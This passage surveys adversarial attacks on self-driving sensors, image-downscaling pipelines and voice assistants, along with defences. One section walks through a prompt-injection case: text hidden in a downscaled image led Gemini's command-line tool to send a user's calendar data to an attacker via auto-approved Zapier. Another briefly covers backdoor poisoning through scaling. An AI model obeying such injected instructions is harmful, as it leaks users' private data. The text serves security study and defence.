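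That score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The 99% drop shows that working lidar was not enough to keep these models driving normally. It does not mean that most drives ended in a crash, because a car that stops almost immediately scores nearly zero even if it hits nothing.

Evidence on sensor fusion is scarce. Only seven of the 48 studies in the review by Khan and colleagues attack fusion systems, and several of those manipulate a single sensor. Sixteen propose defences based on fusion, often without testing them against the attack they study. The reviewers attribute this gap partly to how hard it is to synchronise attacks on several sensors, and partly to a belief that redundancy is inherently secure.

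Their own experiment does little to fill the gap. They pasted a picture of a pedestrian into recorded camera images and added matching points to the lidar scans. The model reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene. But they inserted convincing data in software, so a properly working detector should report a pedestrian. They also used PointPillars, which they elsewhere list as a lidar algorithm, so the camera picture may not have affected the result.

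### From simulation to real vehicles

Khan and colleagues found real-world tests in only 15 of the 48 studies, and even fewer covered varied weather and lighting. Such tests require closed tracks, safety drivers and expensive cars. Simulators are cheaper, but common ones do not realistically model how fog weakens a laser or how a bright beam overloads a camera sensor.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* reports a projection attack on a small wheeled robot that steers by camera alone at 1 to 2 m/s. After the robot had driven normally for five seconds, a projector cast false lane lines on the track. Over ten runs, steering differed from its normal average by 0.27 on the robot's own scale, compared with 0.02 without an attack. A published extract from the logs shows steering values of about 0.29 in frames without an attack, so the robot did not swerve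 unusually sharply. The researchers did not measure whether the robot left the lane.

Running attacks on the robot revealed effects that tests on stored images would miss. In one white-box attack, the robot's own computer calculated new noise in ten steps for some frames. This increased processing time by 3,360% and cut the frame rate by 68.5%, so the attack disrupted the robot partly by overloading it. The projected lines altered the steering without slowing the computer, so a monitor that tracks only processing load would not detect them.

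Speed and light also affected the measurements. Above 3 m/s (about 11 km/h), the robot steered less steadily even without an attack, so the effect of an attack was harder to isolate. Below 50 lux, its normal performance also declined. The experiment had no matching simulation, so it does not show how much effectiveness simulated attacks lose on real hardware.

The dirt patches targeted OpenPilot, software that people install in ordinary cars, which makes them more relevant to road traffic than an attack on a laboratory robot. But OpenPilot's code is public, while most manufacturers keep theirs secret. Khan and colleagues also list a lane-detection attack on "AutoPilot", the name of Tesla's driver assistant. They place it in their column for simulation tools, so the entry does not establish what happened on a road.

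Zimmer and colleagues tested the infrared attack with real cameras, including one of a type found in driving systems, but used open models instead of a manufacturer's software. They reported their findings to Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and the sensor maker OnSemi. A test on a production car would also have to check whether its camera lets infrared light through and whether sign memory or map data corrects the model's mistake.

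## Image downscaling before the model sees the picture

An attacker who can submit an image file may exploit how software processes the picture before the model receives it. Many systems first shrink large pictures, and common shrinking methods ignore most of the pixels. By changing only the pixels these methods use, an attacker can make a picture that looks ordinary at full size but becomes a different picture, or shows hidden text, when shrunk.

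### How software shrinks a picture

Many image classifiers accept only one input size. VGG-19 takes 224×224-pixel images, and Inception-v3 takes 299×299. Phone photos are far larger, so the software around the model has to shrink them. Newer models are often more flexible, but the products built on them may still shrink large uploads.

The software computes each pixel of the small picture by taking a weighted average of the pixels near the matching point in the large picture. The common methods differ in how many pixels they include and how much weight each one gets. The table shows these differences for a 2240×2240 picture reduced to 224×224 without smoothing, where each new pixel stands for a block of 10×10 old ones.

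| Method | How it sets each new pixel | Share of the original pixels used |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | Copies the closest pixel | 1% |
| Bilinear | Mixes up to four pixels, with more weight on closer ones | At most 4% |
| Bicubic | Mixes up to 16 pixels, weighted along a smooth curve | At most 16% |
| Area | Averages all 100 pixels in the block equally | 100% |

These shares follow from a general limit that Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, derived for the share $r$ of pixels that affect the result:

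$$r\le\frac{\sigma_h\,\sigma_v}{\beta_h\,\beta_v}$$

Here $\beta_h$ and $\beta_v$ are the horizontal and vertical factors by which the picture shrinks, and $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_v$ are the width and height, in pixels, of the neighbourhood that the method averages. For bicubic scaling in the example, the limit is (4×4)/(10×10), or 16%. The true share can be lower, because when the matching point falls exactly on one pixel, its neighbours get no weight. This happened at every whole-number ratio in the TensorFlow version the researchers examined, so bilinear and bicubic scaling would also use only 1% of the pixels in the example.

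Software can avoid skipping pixels by smoothing the picture while shrinking it, a technique called antialiasing. Pillow, a popular imaging library, widens the area it averages for each output pixel in proportion to the downscaling ratio, for every method except nearest-neighbour. At a ratio of ten, its bilinear method averages over 20×20 pixels, so adjacent areas overlap and every original pixel contributes.

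### Hiding one picture inside another

*Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the image-scaling attack. In one of its examples, a picture of sheep becomes a picture of a wolf when downscaled (described in *Exploring an Attack on Image Scaling Algorithms*, Bentham's Gaze, 2021).

The attacker starts with a source image $S$, which people will see, and a small target image $T$, which the model should receive. The task is to find the smallest change $\Delta$ to the source that makes it shrink to the target:

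$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\mathrm{scale}(S+\Delta)-T\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

The expression on the left is the sum of the squared changes to the source. Here $\epsilon$ limits how far any pixel of the shrunken picture may differ from the target. It is not a perturbation budget, because only the minimisation limits the change to the source. Each pixel must also keep a valid colour value.

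The attack doesn't depend on the model or its training data, so the attacker needs no surrogate model or gradients. The attacker only needs to know the scaling method and the size of the downscaled picture. Even a classifier that resisted every ordinary adversarial example would give the attacker's label, because it would be correctly labelling the picture it received.

Lohn (2020) measured the effect in *Downscaling Attack and Defense* with 1,000 pairs of photographs. In each pair, he hid a 299×299 picture in a 2000×2000 one by changing about 9% of the larger picture's pixels, then shrank the result with TensorFlow's default bilinear method.

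| Classifier and input | Gives the large picture's label | Gives the hidden picture's label |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (299×299), unaltered images | 86.9% | 0.2% |
| Inception-v3, altered images | 0.2% | 86.6% |
| Inception-v3, altered images, antialiasing on | 82.1% | 0.3% |
| VGG-16 (224×224), unaltered images | 71.3% | 0.1% |
| VGG-16, altered images | 34.3% | 0.0% |

*Source: Lohn.*

Inception-v3 recognised the hidden pictures as well as it recognises unaltered ones. VGG-16 never recognised them, because its software shrinks pictures to a different size and so keeps different pixels. Its accuracy on the large pictures still halved, since scattered pixels from the hidden picture ended up in the small version as noise. An attacker who gets the size wrong may therefore cause errors but cannot choose which ones.

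### Aliasing as the root cause

The attack exploits aliasing, the false patterns that come from sampling a signal too rarely. In a film, a wheel can seem to turn backwards because the camera takes too few frames per second to follow the spokes. According to the sampling theorem, regular samples can capture a signal only if there are at least two for each cycle of its fastest variation. With fewer samples, quite different signals can produce the same values.

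Shrinking a picture involves sampling its pixels at regular intervals. An image-scaling attack adds fine detail at the same spacing, so the samples capture the added detail and miss most of the original picture. Quiring and colleagues describe this as targeted aliasing. They trace the weakness to a high shrinking ratio combined with an algorithm that computes each output pixel from only a few neighbouring input pixels. The attacker can often control the ratio by submitting a larger picture, but the developer's choice of library determines how many neighbouring pixels are used.

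Averaging makes the attack easier to see. Suppose all 100 pixels in a 10×10 block have a brightness of 50, and the attacker wants the block to shrink to one pixel with a brightness of 200. With nearest-neighbour scaling, raising one pixel by 150 is enough, and the block still looks dark. With area scaling, which averages the block's pixels, their total brightness has to rise by 15,000. The attacker could raise every pixel by 150 or turn about 73 of them white, but either way the block would look bright in the full-size picture.

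Quiring and colleagues tested this on photographs from ImageNet. With TensorFlow and the imaging library OpenCV, the shrunken pictures almost always got the target's label. The researchers also asked 36 people what they could see in the full-size images. Once the scaling ratio exceeded five, most people recognised only the source. In attacks on Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, people always recognised the target as well. The study measured whether people could identify the target, so some may have noticed odd specks without knowing what they meant.

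The researchers also designed two attacks for area scaling. Both produced the target's label every time, but only by largely overwriting the source image. The attack designed to change as few pixels as possible typically changed about half of them, and always at least 28%. Choosing a source that already resembled the target did not hide the changes.

### Identifying a hidden scaling method

Companies seldom publish how their products downscale images, but only a few methods and sizes are common. An attacker can therefore guess the settings and test the guess using the product's answers.

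Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, tested guesses about how a system shrinks images, using only the labels that its classifier returned. They first found two almost identical images with different labels, so close to the decision boundary that most further changes would flip at least one label. They then altered both images in a way that would have no effect after shrinking if their guess was right. If either label changed, the guess was wrong, but if both stayed the same through enough of these tests, it was probably right.

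The researchers tried the method on classifiers hosted by Hugging Face, which publishes most models' settings, so they could check the results. Identifying a resizing method took 632 queries on average when the size could be anything from 200 to 800 pixels, and about 49 when they considered only common settings. Identifying how much of the border a system cropped took 52 queries, and identifying the strength of JPEG compression took 70. An attacker only has to do this once per system, because the answers apply to every later attack on it.

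Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, an August 2025 blog post, describes using test images to identify how a system downscales pictures. The security company's researchers built a set of images with checkerboards, concentric circles, bands and slanted edges. Each scaling method distorts these patterns differently, for example by blurring edges, adding faint echoes beside them or creating false colours. Libraries also differ slightly in how they implement the same method, so the distortions usually revealed both the method and the library.

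### Hidden instructions in Google's products

Trail of Bits used image scaling for prompt injection, an attack in which someone puts instructions into material that a model processes, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The pictures looked harmless at full size, but written instructions appeared when the product shrank them before passing them to the model. The attack therefore did not require the model to misread the picture it received.

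The attack worked on several products that use Google's Gemini models: Gemini's command-line tool, web interface and API, and Vertex AI Studio, a site where developers try out models. It also worked on Google Assistant on an Android phone and on Genspark, an AI service from another company. The researchers concluded that many more products were vulnerable.

The software shrank the image after the user had chosen it and did not show the result, so the user and the model saw different pictures. The command-line tool had no preview. Vertex AI Studio displayed only the full-size original, which could falsely reassure someone who checked it.

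The most serious demonstration connected the command-line tool to Zapier, a service that lets software act in other applications. The researchers used Zapier's default configuration, which marked Zapier as trusted and so approved all its actions without asking the user. When a user uploaded the altered picture, the hidden text made Gemini use Zapier to send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address.

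This was a system-level success, since private data left the account. The attack required the user to upload the attacker's picture, and the tool had to have access to the calendar and email and act without confirmation. If the tool had asked first, the user would have seen that it was about to send an email they hadn't requested. The blog post shows that the attack was possible but reports no success rates, and it describes the theft step by step only for the command-line tool.

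### Cheaper query-based attacks

Knowing how a system prepares its input also helps an attacker adding ordinary adversarial noise. A label-only attack sends the system slightly altered copies of an image. If the system shrinks these copies, most of the alterations disappear, and the attacker wastes queries on changes that never reach the model.

Sitawarin and colleagues measured this on ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. The table gives the average size of the change needed to fool the classifier, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes on a colour scale from 0 to 1. Smaller numbers mean a stronger attack. The untargeted attack is HopSkipJump and the targeted attack is QEBA. Both are published label-only methods.

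| Step before the model | Untargeted, step ignored | Untargeted, step known | Targeted, step ignored | Targeted, step known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – | 19.1 | – |
| Crop, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 | 22.2 | 19.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour, 1024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 | 90.5 | 19.4 |
| Bilinear, 1024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 | 90.3 | 30.0 |
| Bicubic, 1024 to 224 | 20.6 | 4.5 | 91.2 | 23.8 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 | 52.7 | 21.0 |
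| Rounding to 4 bits per colour | 9.7 | 3.1 | 56.4 | 28.8 |

*Source: Sitawarin and colleagues.*

Geometry explains the result for nearest-neighbour scaling. Shrinking an image from 1024 to 224 pixels per side keeps about 4.8% of its pixels, so a change spread evenly over the picture keeps about 4.8% of its squared length, or 22% of its length. To have the same effect on the model, the change has to be 1024/224, or about 4.6, times as large. Multiplying 3.6 by this factor gives 16.5, which matches the researchers' measurement.

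For cropping and resizing, the informed attacker searches for an adversarial image at the model's input size, then finds the smallest change to the original that would produce that image after cropping or resizing. This does not work for compression and rounding, so the attacker instead favours changes that survive those steps. With those two steps, the informed untargeted attack needed a smaller change than an attack on the model without preprocessing. This is probably because rounding enlarges a small change that crosses a rounding threshold.

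In two tests with the targeted attack, progress levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and the version that didn't know the preprocessing never caught up with the one that did. The researchers conclude that getting the preprocessing right matters more than using a stronger attack. Their figures support this for resizing, where the weakest informed attack beat the strongest uninformed one, but not for cropping. Sign-OPT, an older attack, needed a change of 5.8 even when it took the cropping into account, while HopSkipJump needed only 4.2 without that knowledge.

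Knowing the preprocessing steps helped the attacker less when a system combined several of them, as real systems usually do. For a system that resized and cropped images and stored colours in 8 bits, knowing the steps reduced the size of the targeted attack's change to the image from 122.4 to 97.9. When JPEG compression replaced the 8-bit rounding, knowing the steps reduced it from 283.1 to 153.7.

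*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2021) had already combined label-only attacks with scaling. Its method draws random noise at the size of the small picture and projects it back to full size, so that each query changes mainly the pixels that affect the downscaled picture. Gao and colleagues reported smaller changes for the same number of queries and also demonstrated the problem on a commercial image-analysis service. Sitawarin and colleagues compared the two methods on nearest-neighbour scaling. In the untargeted test, the methods needed changes of almost equal size, at 3.9 and 3.7. In the targeted test with QEBA, Gao and colleagues' method needed a change of 32.2, compared with 19.4 for the newer method.

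### Attacks on a camera's raw image

A digital camera also processes a picture before anyone sees it. Each pixel on its sensor records one brightness value through a coloured filter. The camera's software then balances the colours, fills in the two missing colour values for each pixel, removes noise, adjusts the tones and compresses the result.

Li and Chen (2022), in *Adversarial RAW*, applied the image-scaling attack to raw sensor data, altering it so that the finished photograph looked normal but became a different picture when downscaled. The attacker has to predict the effects of both the camera's processing and the later scaling. If the camera's processing is secret or not differentiable, the attacker trains a surrogate network to imitate the camera, rather than the classifier, and uses the surrogate's gradients.

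People rarely look at raw data, so nobody is likely to notice the changes at that stage. But the attacker must alter data between the sensor and the camera's processor, which normally means controlling the device or its software. Someone with that much access would often have simpler ways to interfere. The attack is more plausible where one organisation collects raw files and another processes them.

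### Smoothing and filtering

Antialiasing removes the cause of the attack by smoothing the image before downscaling. In Lohn's test, it reduced the hidden pictures' success to chance. It also blurred the images slightly, which lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by about two percentage points, and it could be orders of magnitude slower for large pictures.

Area scaling also prevents the attack, though traces of the hidden picture can remain in the small version and sometimes cause a wrong label. Quiring and colleagues therefore developed a filter that repairs the picture before scaling. It finds the pixels the scaling method will use and replaces each with the median of the pixels around it. The filter restored the original label for at least 99.6% of attacked images and took far less time than running the classifier. An attacker who knew about the filter had to alter about 40% of the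 surrounding pixels before the hidden picture's label began to appear, and even changing 20% left obvious traces.

Gao and colleagues nevertheless got around this median filter, along with three methods for detecting scaling attacks. Only a filter that picks replacement pixels at random withstood their attack. Replacing a whole picture takes large changes, which the median filter removes or makes visible, but Gao and colleagues only needed to hide a small adversarial perturbation, and enough of it survived to fool the model. Safe scaling therefore prevents an attacker from turning one picture into another, but it does not make the classifier robust. Attackers can also design perturbations that survive ordinary resizing.

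### Detecting altered pictures

Detection is useful when a company wants to know whether someone is attacking it, or cannot change the scaling software. It can also help find tampered training data. In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) used scaling to hide a small black square in training images, so that the trained network gave a chosen label to any picture with the square. Two early detectors shrank each picture, enlarged it again and compared the result with the original. They missed the square because it changed too little of the picture.

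*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) presents two kinds of improved detector. The first looks for the regular spacing of the altered pixels, which appears as sharp peaks in the picture's frequency spectrum. The second compares the pixels that the scaling method uses with those around them. Both kinds detected 99% to 100% of attacks that replaced the whole picture. When the attacker changed only a small area, the first kind detected 90% of attacks and the second at least 75%.

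When the attacker knew about the detectors, the comparison with surrounding pixels still worked, but the search for regular spacing, which had ranked higher before, failed. Quiring and colleagues recommend using both. These tests used pictures meant to fool classifiers, and hidden text for a vision-language model may leave different traces.

### Upload limits, previews and confirmation

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking pictures, so that the model receives the same pixels the user sees. The limit is inconvenient for people with large photographs, and if the product's app shrinks them automatically before uploading, the same weakness exists on the user's device.

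If images must be downscaled, the company advises showing users the exact picture the model will receive, including in command-line tools and APIs. In the company's demonstration, a preview would have revealed the hidden instructions to anyone who looked. Previews do little to protect systems that process pictures automatically, and users who see previews every day may stop checking them.

Trail of Bits considers it more important to limit what a successful injection can do. Text in a picture should not be able to trigger a sensitive action, such as sending an email, without the user's confirmation. Requiring confirmation also protects against instructions hidden in web pages or documents. It does not prevent a hidden picture from changing a classifier's label, so a content filter or medical system would still need safe scaling.

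### Why products remained exposed

Lohn called the defence "trivial" in 2020, but only for defenders who know about the threat. He was largely right about prevention, since defenders can turn on antialiasing with one setting. He also called detection trivial, pointing to the regular pattern that the attack leaves, but a well-informed attacker can hide that pattern.

TensorFlow and OpenCV were vulnerable by default when Lohn wrote, so developers had to choose the safe setting themselves. That setting, antialiasing, made scaling slower and results slightly less accurate. Developers using PyTorch, another framework, could also lose protection unintentionally if they switched from Pillow, which it normally used, to a faster version built on OpenCV.

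There was also little sign that the problem was urgent. In a 2020 press release from TU Braunschweig, where Quiring and colleagues worked, Konrad Rieck said that no attacks had been reported. As models began to accept more input sizes, the problem could seem limited to older classifiers, even though the products built around newer models still downscaled images.

In 2020, attackers could use a hidden picture to give a classifier the wrong input or help them tamper with its training data. By 2025, the possible damage had grown, because they could use the same weakness to pass written instructions to a model with access to a user's calendar and email.

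## Voice assistants and speech recognition

A voice assistant accepts commands from any sound its microphone picks up, including sound from a nearby loudspeaker. An attacker could play a recorded command, but anyone in the room would understand it. Researchers have therefore looked for sounds that an assistant recognises as speech but people do not. Some of these attacks target the speech model, while others exploit the microphone or the signal processing before the model.

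### From sound to text

A microphone has a thin membrane that moves with the air pressure, and its circuits turn this movement into a voltage. An amplifier strengthens the signal, and a low-pass filter removes frequencies above about 20 kHz, the upper limit of human hearing. A converter then samples the filtered signal, typically 44,100 times a second.

Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs*, a review of attacks on speech systems, describe the steps that follow. The software picks out the parts that contain speech and divides them into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds. For each frame, it calculates how strongly each frequency is present. If $s_0,\dots,s_{N-1}$ are the samples in a frame, the Fourier transform gives two numbers, $a_k$ and $b_k$, for each frequency $k$:

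$$F_k=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}s_n\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N}=a_k+ib_k,\qquad |F_k|=\sqrt{a_k^2+b_k^2}$$

The magnitude $|F_k|$ is the strength of that frequency. Many systems keep the magnitude and discard the phase, which describes how the waves line up in time. They then group the frequencies into bands that imitate human hearing and put the strengths on a logarithmic scale.

A neural network turns these features into probabilities for possible characters or speech sounds in each frame. Because a sound usually lasts several frames, the raw output for "lock" might be "llo-ockk". A decoder searches for the most likely words, and the assistant acts on the resulting text.

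| Stage | Weakness | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone and amplifier | Ultrasound can create a signal in the audible range | DolphinAttack |
| Filtering and frequency analysis | Very different sounds can produce similar features | Hidden voice commands |
| Speech model and decoder | Small changes to a recording can produce a chosen transcript | Devil's Whisper, Occam |

Most assistants accept a command only after a wake phrase. When researchers first tested these attacks, Amazon's Alexa accepted its wake phrase from anyone. Apple's Siri checked whether the voice saying the wake phrase resembled the device owner's, but neither assistant checked who spoke the command that followed.

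### Inaudible commands

An ideal microphone produces a voltage proportional to the sound pressure. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, exploited the fact that real microphones and amplifiers add a small squared term:

$$s_{\text{out}}=A\,s_{\text{in}}+B\,s_{\text{in}}^2$$

The attacker takes an ordinary voice command $m(t)$ and uses it to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone with frequency $f_c$, so that $s_{\text{in}}=(1+m(t))\cos(2\pi f_c t)$. Since $\cos^2\theta=\tfrac12(1+\cos2\theta)$, the squared term becomes

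$$B\,s_{\text{in}}^2=B\left(\tfrac12+m(t)+\tfrac12m(t)^2\right)\left(1+\cos(4\pi f_c t)\right)$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives $B\,m(t)$, a copy of the original command at its original frequencies. The low-pass filter removes the ultrasound but keeps this copy because it is at speech frequencies. People hear nothing because the sound in the air contains only ultrasound. The microphone creates the copy before the converter takes any samples, so this is not aliasing.

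Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 16 types of device running seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now, Alexa and Microsoft's Cortana. They made an iPhone start a video call, switched a phone to airplane mode and operated an Audi's navigation system. The table shows the greatest distance at which the attack worked on some of the devices.

| Device | Command | Wake phrase |
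|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | 175 cm | 110 cm |
| Amazon Echo | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | 111 cm | 164 cm |
| Galaxy S6 Edge | 36 cm | 56 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | 18 cm | 12 cm |
| Audi Q3 | 10 cm | Not applicable |
| iPhone 6 Plus | Failed | 2 cm |

*Source: Zhang and colleagues.*

According to the paper's text, the commands worked on all the hardware, but its table records a failure on the iPhone 6 Plus. The paper later cites that phone's microphone as an example of one that resists the attack well. The attack's range varied greatly among phones running Siri, which suggests that the microphone and its circuits mattered more than the speech model.

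These distances came from laboratory equipment that produced 125 decibels of ultrasound, measured 10 cm from the speaker. A portable version worked from up to 27 cm away. An Apple Watch recognised an inaudible command to turn on airplane mode in every trial with office noise in the background, but in only 30% of trials with street noise.

Other researchers' attacks worked from farther away. Song and Mittal at Princeton University, who worked on the idea at the same time, reported in *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) that their attack always worked on an Android phone at 3 m and worked 80% of the time on an Amazon Echo at 2 m. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) describes a later attack that used an array of ultrasonic speakers to reach Alexa and Google Now from up to 7.6 m. Attackers can't keep extending the range by turning up a single speaker,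 because the speaker itself distorts the sound, which can make the command audible.

Siri's voice check gave only partial protection. Zhang and colleagues trained it on one synthetic voice and then tried the wake phrase in 89 other synthetic voices, 35 of which activated Siri. The rate could be different for a real owner's voice. A nearby owner may also notice the screen light up or hear the assistant reply.

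Manufacturers can address the cause by building microphones that respond less to ultrasound. For existing devices, Zhang and colleagues proposed a classifier that looks for traces the conversion leaves in the recording. It correctly classified all 14 test recordings, seven ordinary and seven from the attack. However, every recording contained the same phrase, and with so few of them, the true error rate could still be almost 20%.

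### Commands that sound like noise

Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, exploited the information that frequency analysis discards. A system that keeps only magnitudes cannot distinguish the Fourier coefficients $(a_k, b_k) = (3, 4)$ from $(5, 0)$, because both pairs have a magnitude of 5. Many different waveforms therefore produce the same features.

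Playing a stretch of sound backwards changes its phase but not the magnitude of any frequency. If an attacker reverses many short stretches of a spoken command, a listener hears abrupt jumps that resemble noise. The features a speech recognition system extracts stay exactly the same only if each reversed stretch coincides with one of the system's frames, and an outsider doesn't know where those begin. In practice, the features remained similar enough for the systems to recognise the words.

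The researchers also scrambled the phase directly, sped up the speech, and added high-pitched tones that the system filters out but people find distracting. These methods require no surrogate model or gradient. The attacker makes several distorted versions of a command and plays them to the system to see which ones it still recognizes. This took fewer than ten queries for the commercial services.

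The attack worked on all 12 models tested, seven of them commercial. Two of the commercial models were Microsoft services that recognise who is speaking. They still identified the original speaker after the distortion, so an attacker with a suitable recording of the victim could pass a voice check. For each of four commands, the researchers then took the most distorted version that still worked, played it through a loudspeaker, recorded it from about 30 cm away and sent the recording to the transcription services.

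| Commercial service | Commands transcribed after playback |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Bing | 4 of 4 |
| Google | 4 of 4 |
| Houndify | 3 of 4 |
| IBM | 3 of 4 |
| Wit.ai | 2 of 4 |

*Source: Abdullah and colleagues.*

These are model-level results, because the researchers sent the recordings to transcription services and no assistant carried out a command. They also left out wake phrases, which assistants recognise especially easily.

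The attack by Abdullah and colleagues depends on people failing to understand words that the system transcribes correctly, whereas most adversarial attacks make the model give a wrong answer. They ran no listening test. They argued from earlier research on hearing that the distortions make speech unintelligible, and that a small study of their own would add only anecdotes. Their experiments therefore show that the systems transcribed the clips correctly, but not how many people would have understood them. Even an unintelligible clip is audible, so someone in the room might look for the source of the noise.

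### Devil's Whisper

In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) hid commands in songs by attacking the speech model itself. They had no access to the models inside commercial assistants, but the same companies sold transcription services that probably used similar models. The researchers queried these services to train a surrogate for each company's system.

Imitating a whole commercial speech system would take far too much data, so the researchers concentrated on ten commands for each target. They generated the commands in 14 synthetic voices, then varied the speed and added noise, because recordings that a system can barely understand reveal more about it than clear speech does. They sent the recordings to the service and kept those it transcribed correctly, usually with high confidence. This took about 1,500 queries, each with around 25 seconds of audio. They then trained a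 small model on the results and about seven hours of public speech recordings.

The attack pairs this surrogate with a larger open model, Kaldi ASpIRE, which is better at recognizing speech in general but has no connection to the target. It first alters the song until the large model's output moves towards the command, then continues on the small model, alternating between the two if necessary. It periodically sends the current version to the real service, and does so more often once the transcript contains some of the right words. These checks add to the 1,500 queries used for training.

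The table shows the number of commands, out of ten, for which the researchers found a working clip. They played the clips aloud to the devices. IBM sold no assistant, so they recorded the playback and submitted the recording to IBM's transcription service.

| Target | Large open model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant | 4 | 10 |
| Google Home | 4 | 9 |
| Microsoft Cortana | 2 | 10 |
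| Amazon Echo | 0 | 10 |
| IBM | 3 | 10 |

*Source: Chen and colleagues.*

Each model contributed something the other lacked. When the researchers used a small model alone, trained with 5,100 queries, its clips fooled Google's transcription service for only one of four commands and never worked on a Google device. When they used both models but trained the small one without the target's answers, the clips again fooled the service for only one of four commands.

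Chen and colleagues report a success rate of 98% (49 of 50), which is the share of commands for which at least one clip worked. They counted a clip as working if the device obeyed it twice in up to 30 plays. The success rate per play was much lower. Google Assistant obeyed the ten clips in 120 of 300 plays, or 40%. An attacker who can repeat a song may need only one success, but each repetition gives people another chance to notice.

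The range also varied. One clip worked on an Echo from 2 m away and another on Cortana from 50 cm. A comparison with simpler attacks used distances of 5 to 15 cm.

In a listening test with 70 participants, the commands were hard to understand, but the alterations to the songs were often noticeable. None of the participants could make out more than half the words of a command the first time they heard it, and only 1.4% could the second time. When the researchers simply mixed a spoken command into the song, the figures were 42.9% and 64.7%. Only 17.5% of responses described the altered songs as normal music, while about two-thirds reported noise and 16% reported somebody talking.

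Occam, an attack published in 2021, needs only the final transcript, whereas Devil's Whisper also uses the service's confidence scores. Occam treats the search for a clip as a large optimisation problem and splits it into smaller ones that it solves together. Its developers reported a 100% success rate on speech and speaker recognition services from companies including Google, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent. The original sound had on average about 26 times the power of the added noise, compared with roughly 9 to 22 times for Devil's Whisper on transcription services. The recordings and targets differed, so these numbers do not show which attack is harder to hear. For voice-controlled devices, Occam's developers made a separate version that sends no queries to the target.

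### Why transfer is harder for speech

*SoK: The Faults in our ASRs* reports that attacks that follow a model's gradient do not transfer easily between speech models, despite the success of Devil's Whisper. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues trained separate copies of the same speech system with the same architecture, data, settings and random starting values, and found that transfer was extremely unlikely even between these copies.

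Attacks transfer less well between speech recognition models than between image models, partly because the attacker usually wants a voice assistant to transcribe the audio as a particular sentence. Targeted attacks also transfer poorly between image models, but a sentence is harder because every word has to match. If each word of a five-word command transferred independently 70% of the time, the whole command would transfer only 17% of the time.

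Speech models also process sound as a sequence. Many use recurrent networks, which carry information forward from earlier frames, so a change at one moment affects how the network processes the next. The attacker therefore has to adjust the whole recording together, and the decoder may then replace an unlikely word with a more common one. The recording also goes through fixed signal processing before it reaches the model, whereas most image classifiers work directly on pixels.

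Chen and colleagues roughly compare the number of queries needed to attack image and speech services. Earlier researchers had used 800 queries to build surrogates for commercial image services, and over 90% of their adversarial examples transferred. For Google's speech service, 5,100 queries produced a transfer rate of only 25%. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the image experiment used simple pictures of handwritten digits.

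Devil's Whisper succeeded because it trained its surrogate model on the target's answers, tested clips on the target's transcription service and kept the ones that worked, rather than relying on blind transfer. Without the surrogate, results varied even within one company. Clips made on the open model worked for all ten commands on Google's service for phone calls, but for none on its service for voice commands.

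Some clips transferred to Siri, which the researchers could not query. In January 2019, seven clips worked on it, most of them made for other companies' assistants, but by July they had stopped working. Songs mixed with a plainly spoken command also failed in seven of eight cases, so the researchers suspected that Apple had updated Siri to ignore speech over music. An update can therefore stop an attack without being designed to.

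Attacks on the earlier stages depend less on the model. A hidden voice command contains the features of real speech, so any system that extracts similar features may recognize it. A better model offers little protection and may even increase the risk, because a model that handles noisy speech better may also recognize more heavily distorted commands. Abdullah and colleagues found that one open model rejected their most distorted clips, probably because its training data contained little noise.

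### Defences that transform the audio

Adversarial noise often depends on fine detail that speech recognition does not need. Chen and colleagues tested this by reducing the sampling rate of their adversarial clips and raising it again before sending them to IBM's service. At a reduced rate of 5,600 samples a second, 20% of the clips still fooled the service, and at 5,200 none did. The service still recognised ordinary speech. The researchers warned that an attacker who knew the rates could design clips to survive the change, but they did not test this.

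WaveGuard (Hussain and colleagues, 2021) detects adversarial audio by transcribing each recording twice, once as received and once after a transformation, and comparing the results. Ordinary speech should produce nearly the same text both times, while an adversarial clip tends to lose its hidden command. Hussain and colleagues also tested WaveGuard against attackers who knew the defence and had full access to the model. These attackers had to add much more noise to evade transformations that rebuilt the sound from features modelled on human hearing than to evade simple ones, such as changing the sampling rate.

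Comparing transcripts from before and after the transformation would probably not stop DolphinAttack or hidden voice commands, because both give the model a genuine spoken command, which should survive the transformation as ordinary speech does. A system could instead check whether the sound came from a person or a loudspeaker. That would cover more kinds of attack, but Abdullah and colleagues caution that false alarms would make the assistant ignore some real users.

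### What carries over to newer systems

The experiments on commercial assistants date from 2017 to 2019, and companies have since retired or replaced much of what the researchers tested, including Microsoft's Cortana and Google Now. Newer assistants increasingly use audio-language models, which take sound and text as input and answer in text or speech. The success rates above do not apply to these models.

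DolphinAttack relies on how a microphone responds to ultrasound, which a new speech model does not change. The attack's success on a current phone depends on how strong that response is, and researchers would have to measure it for each device.

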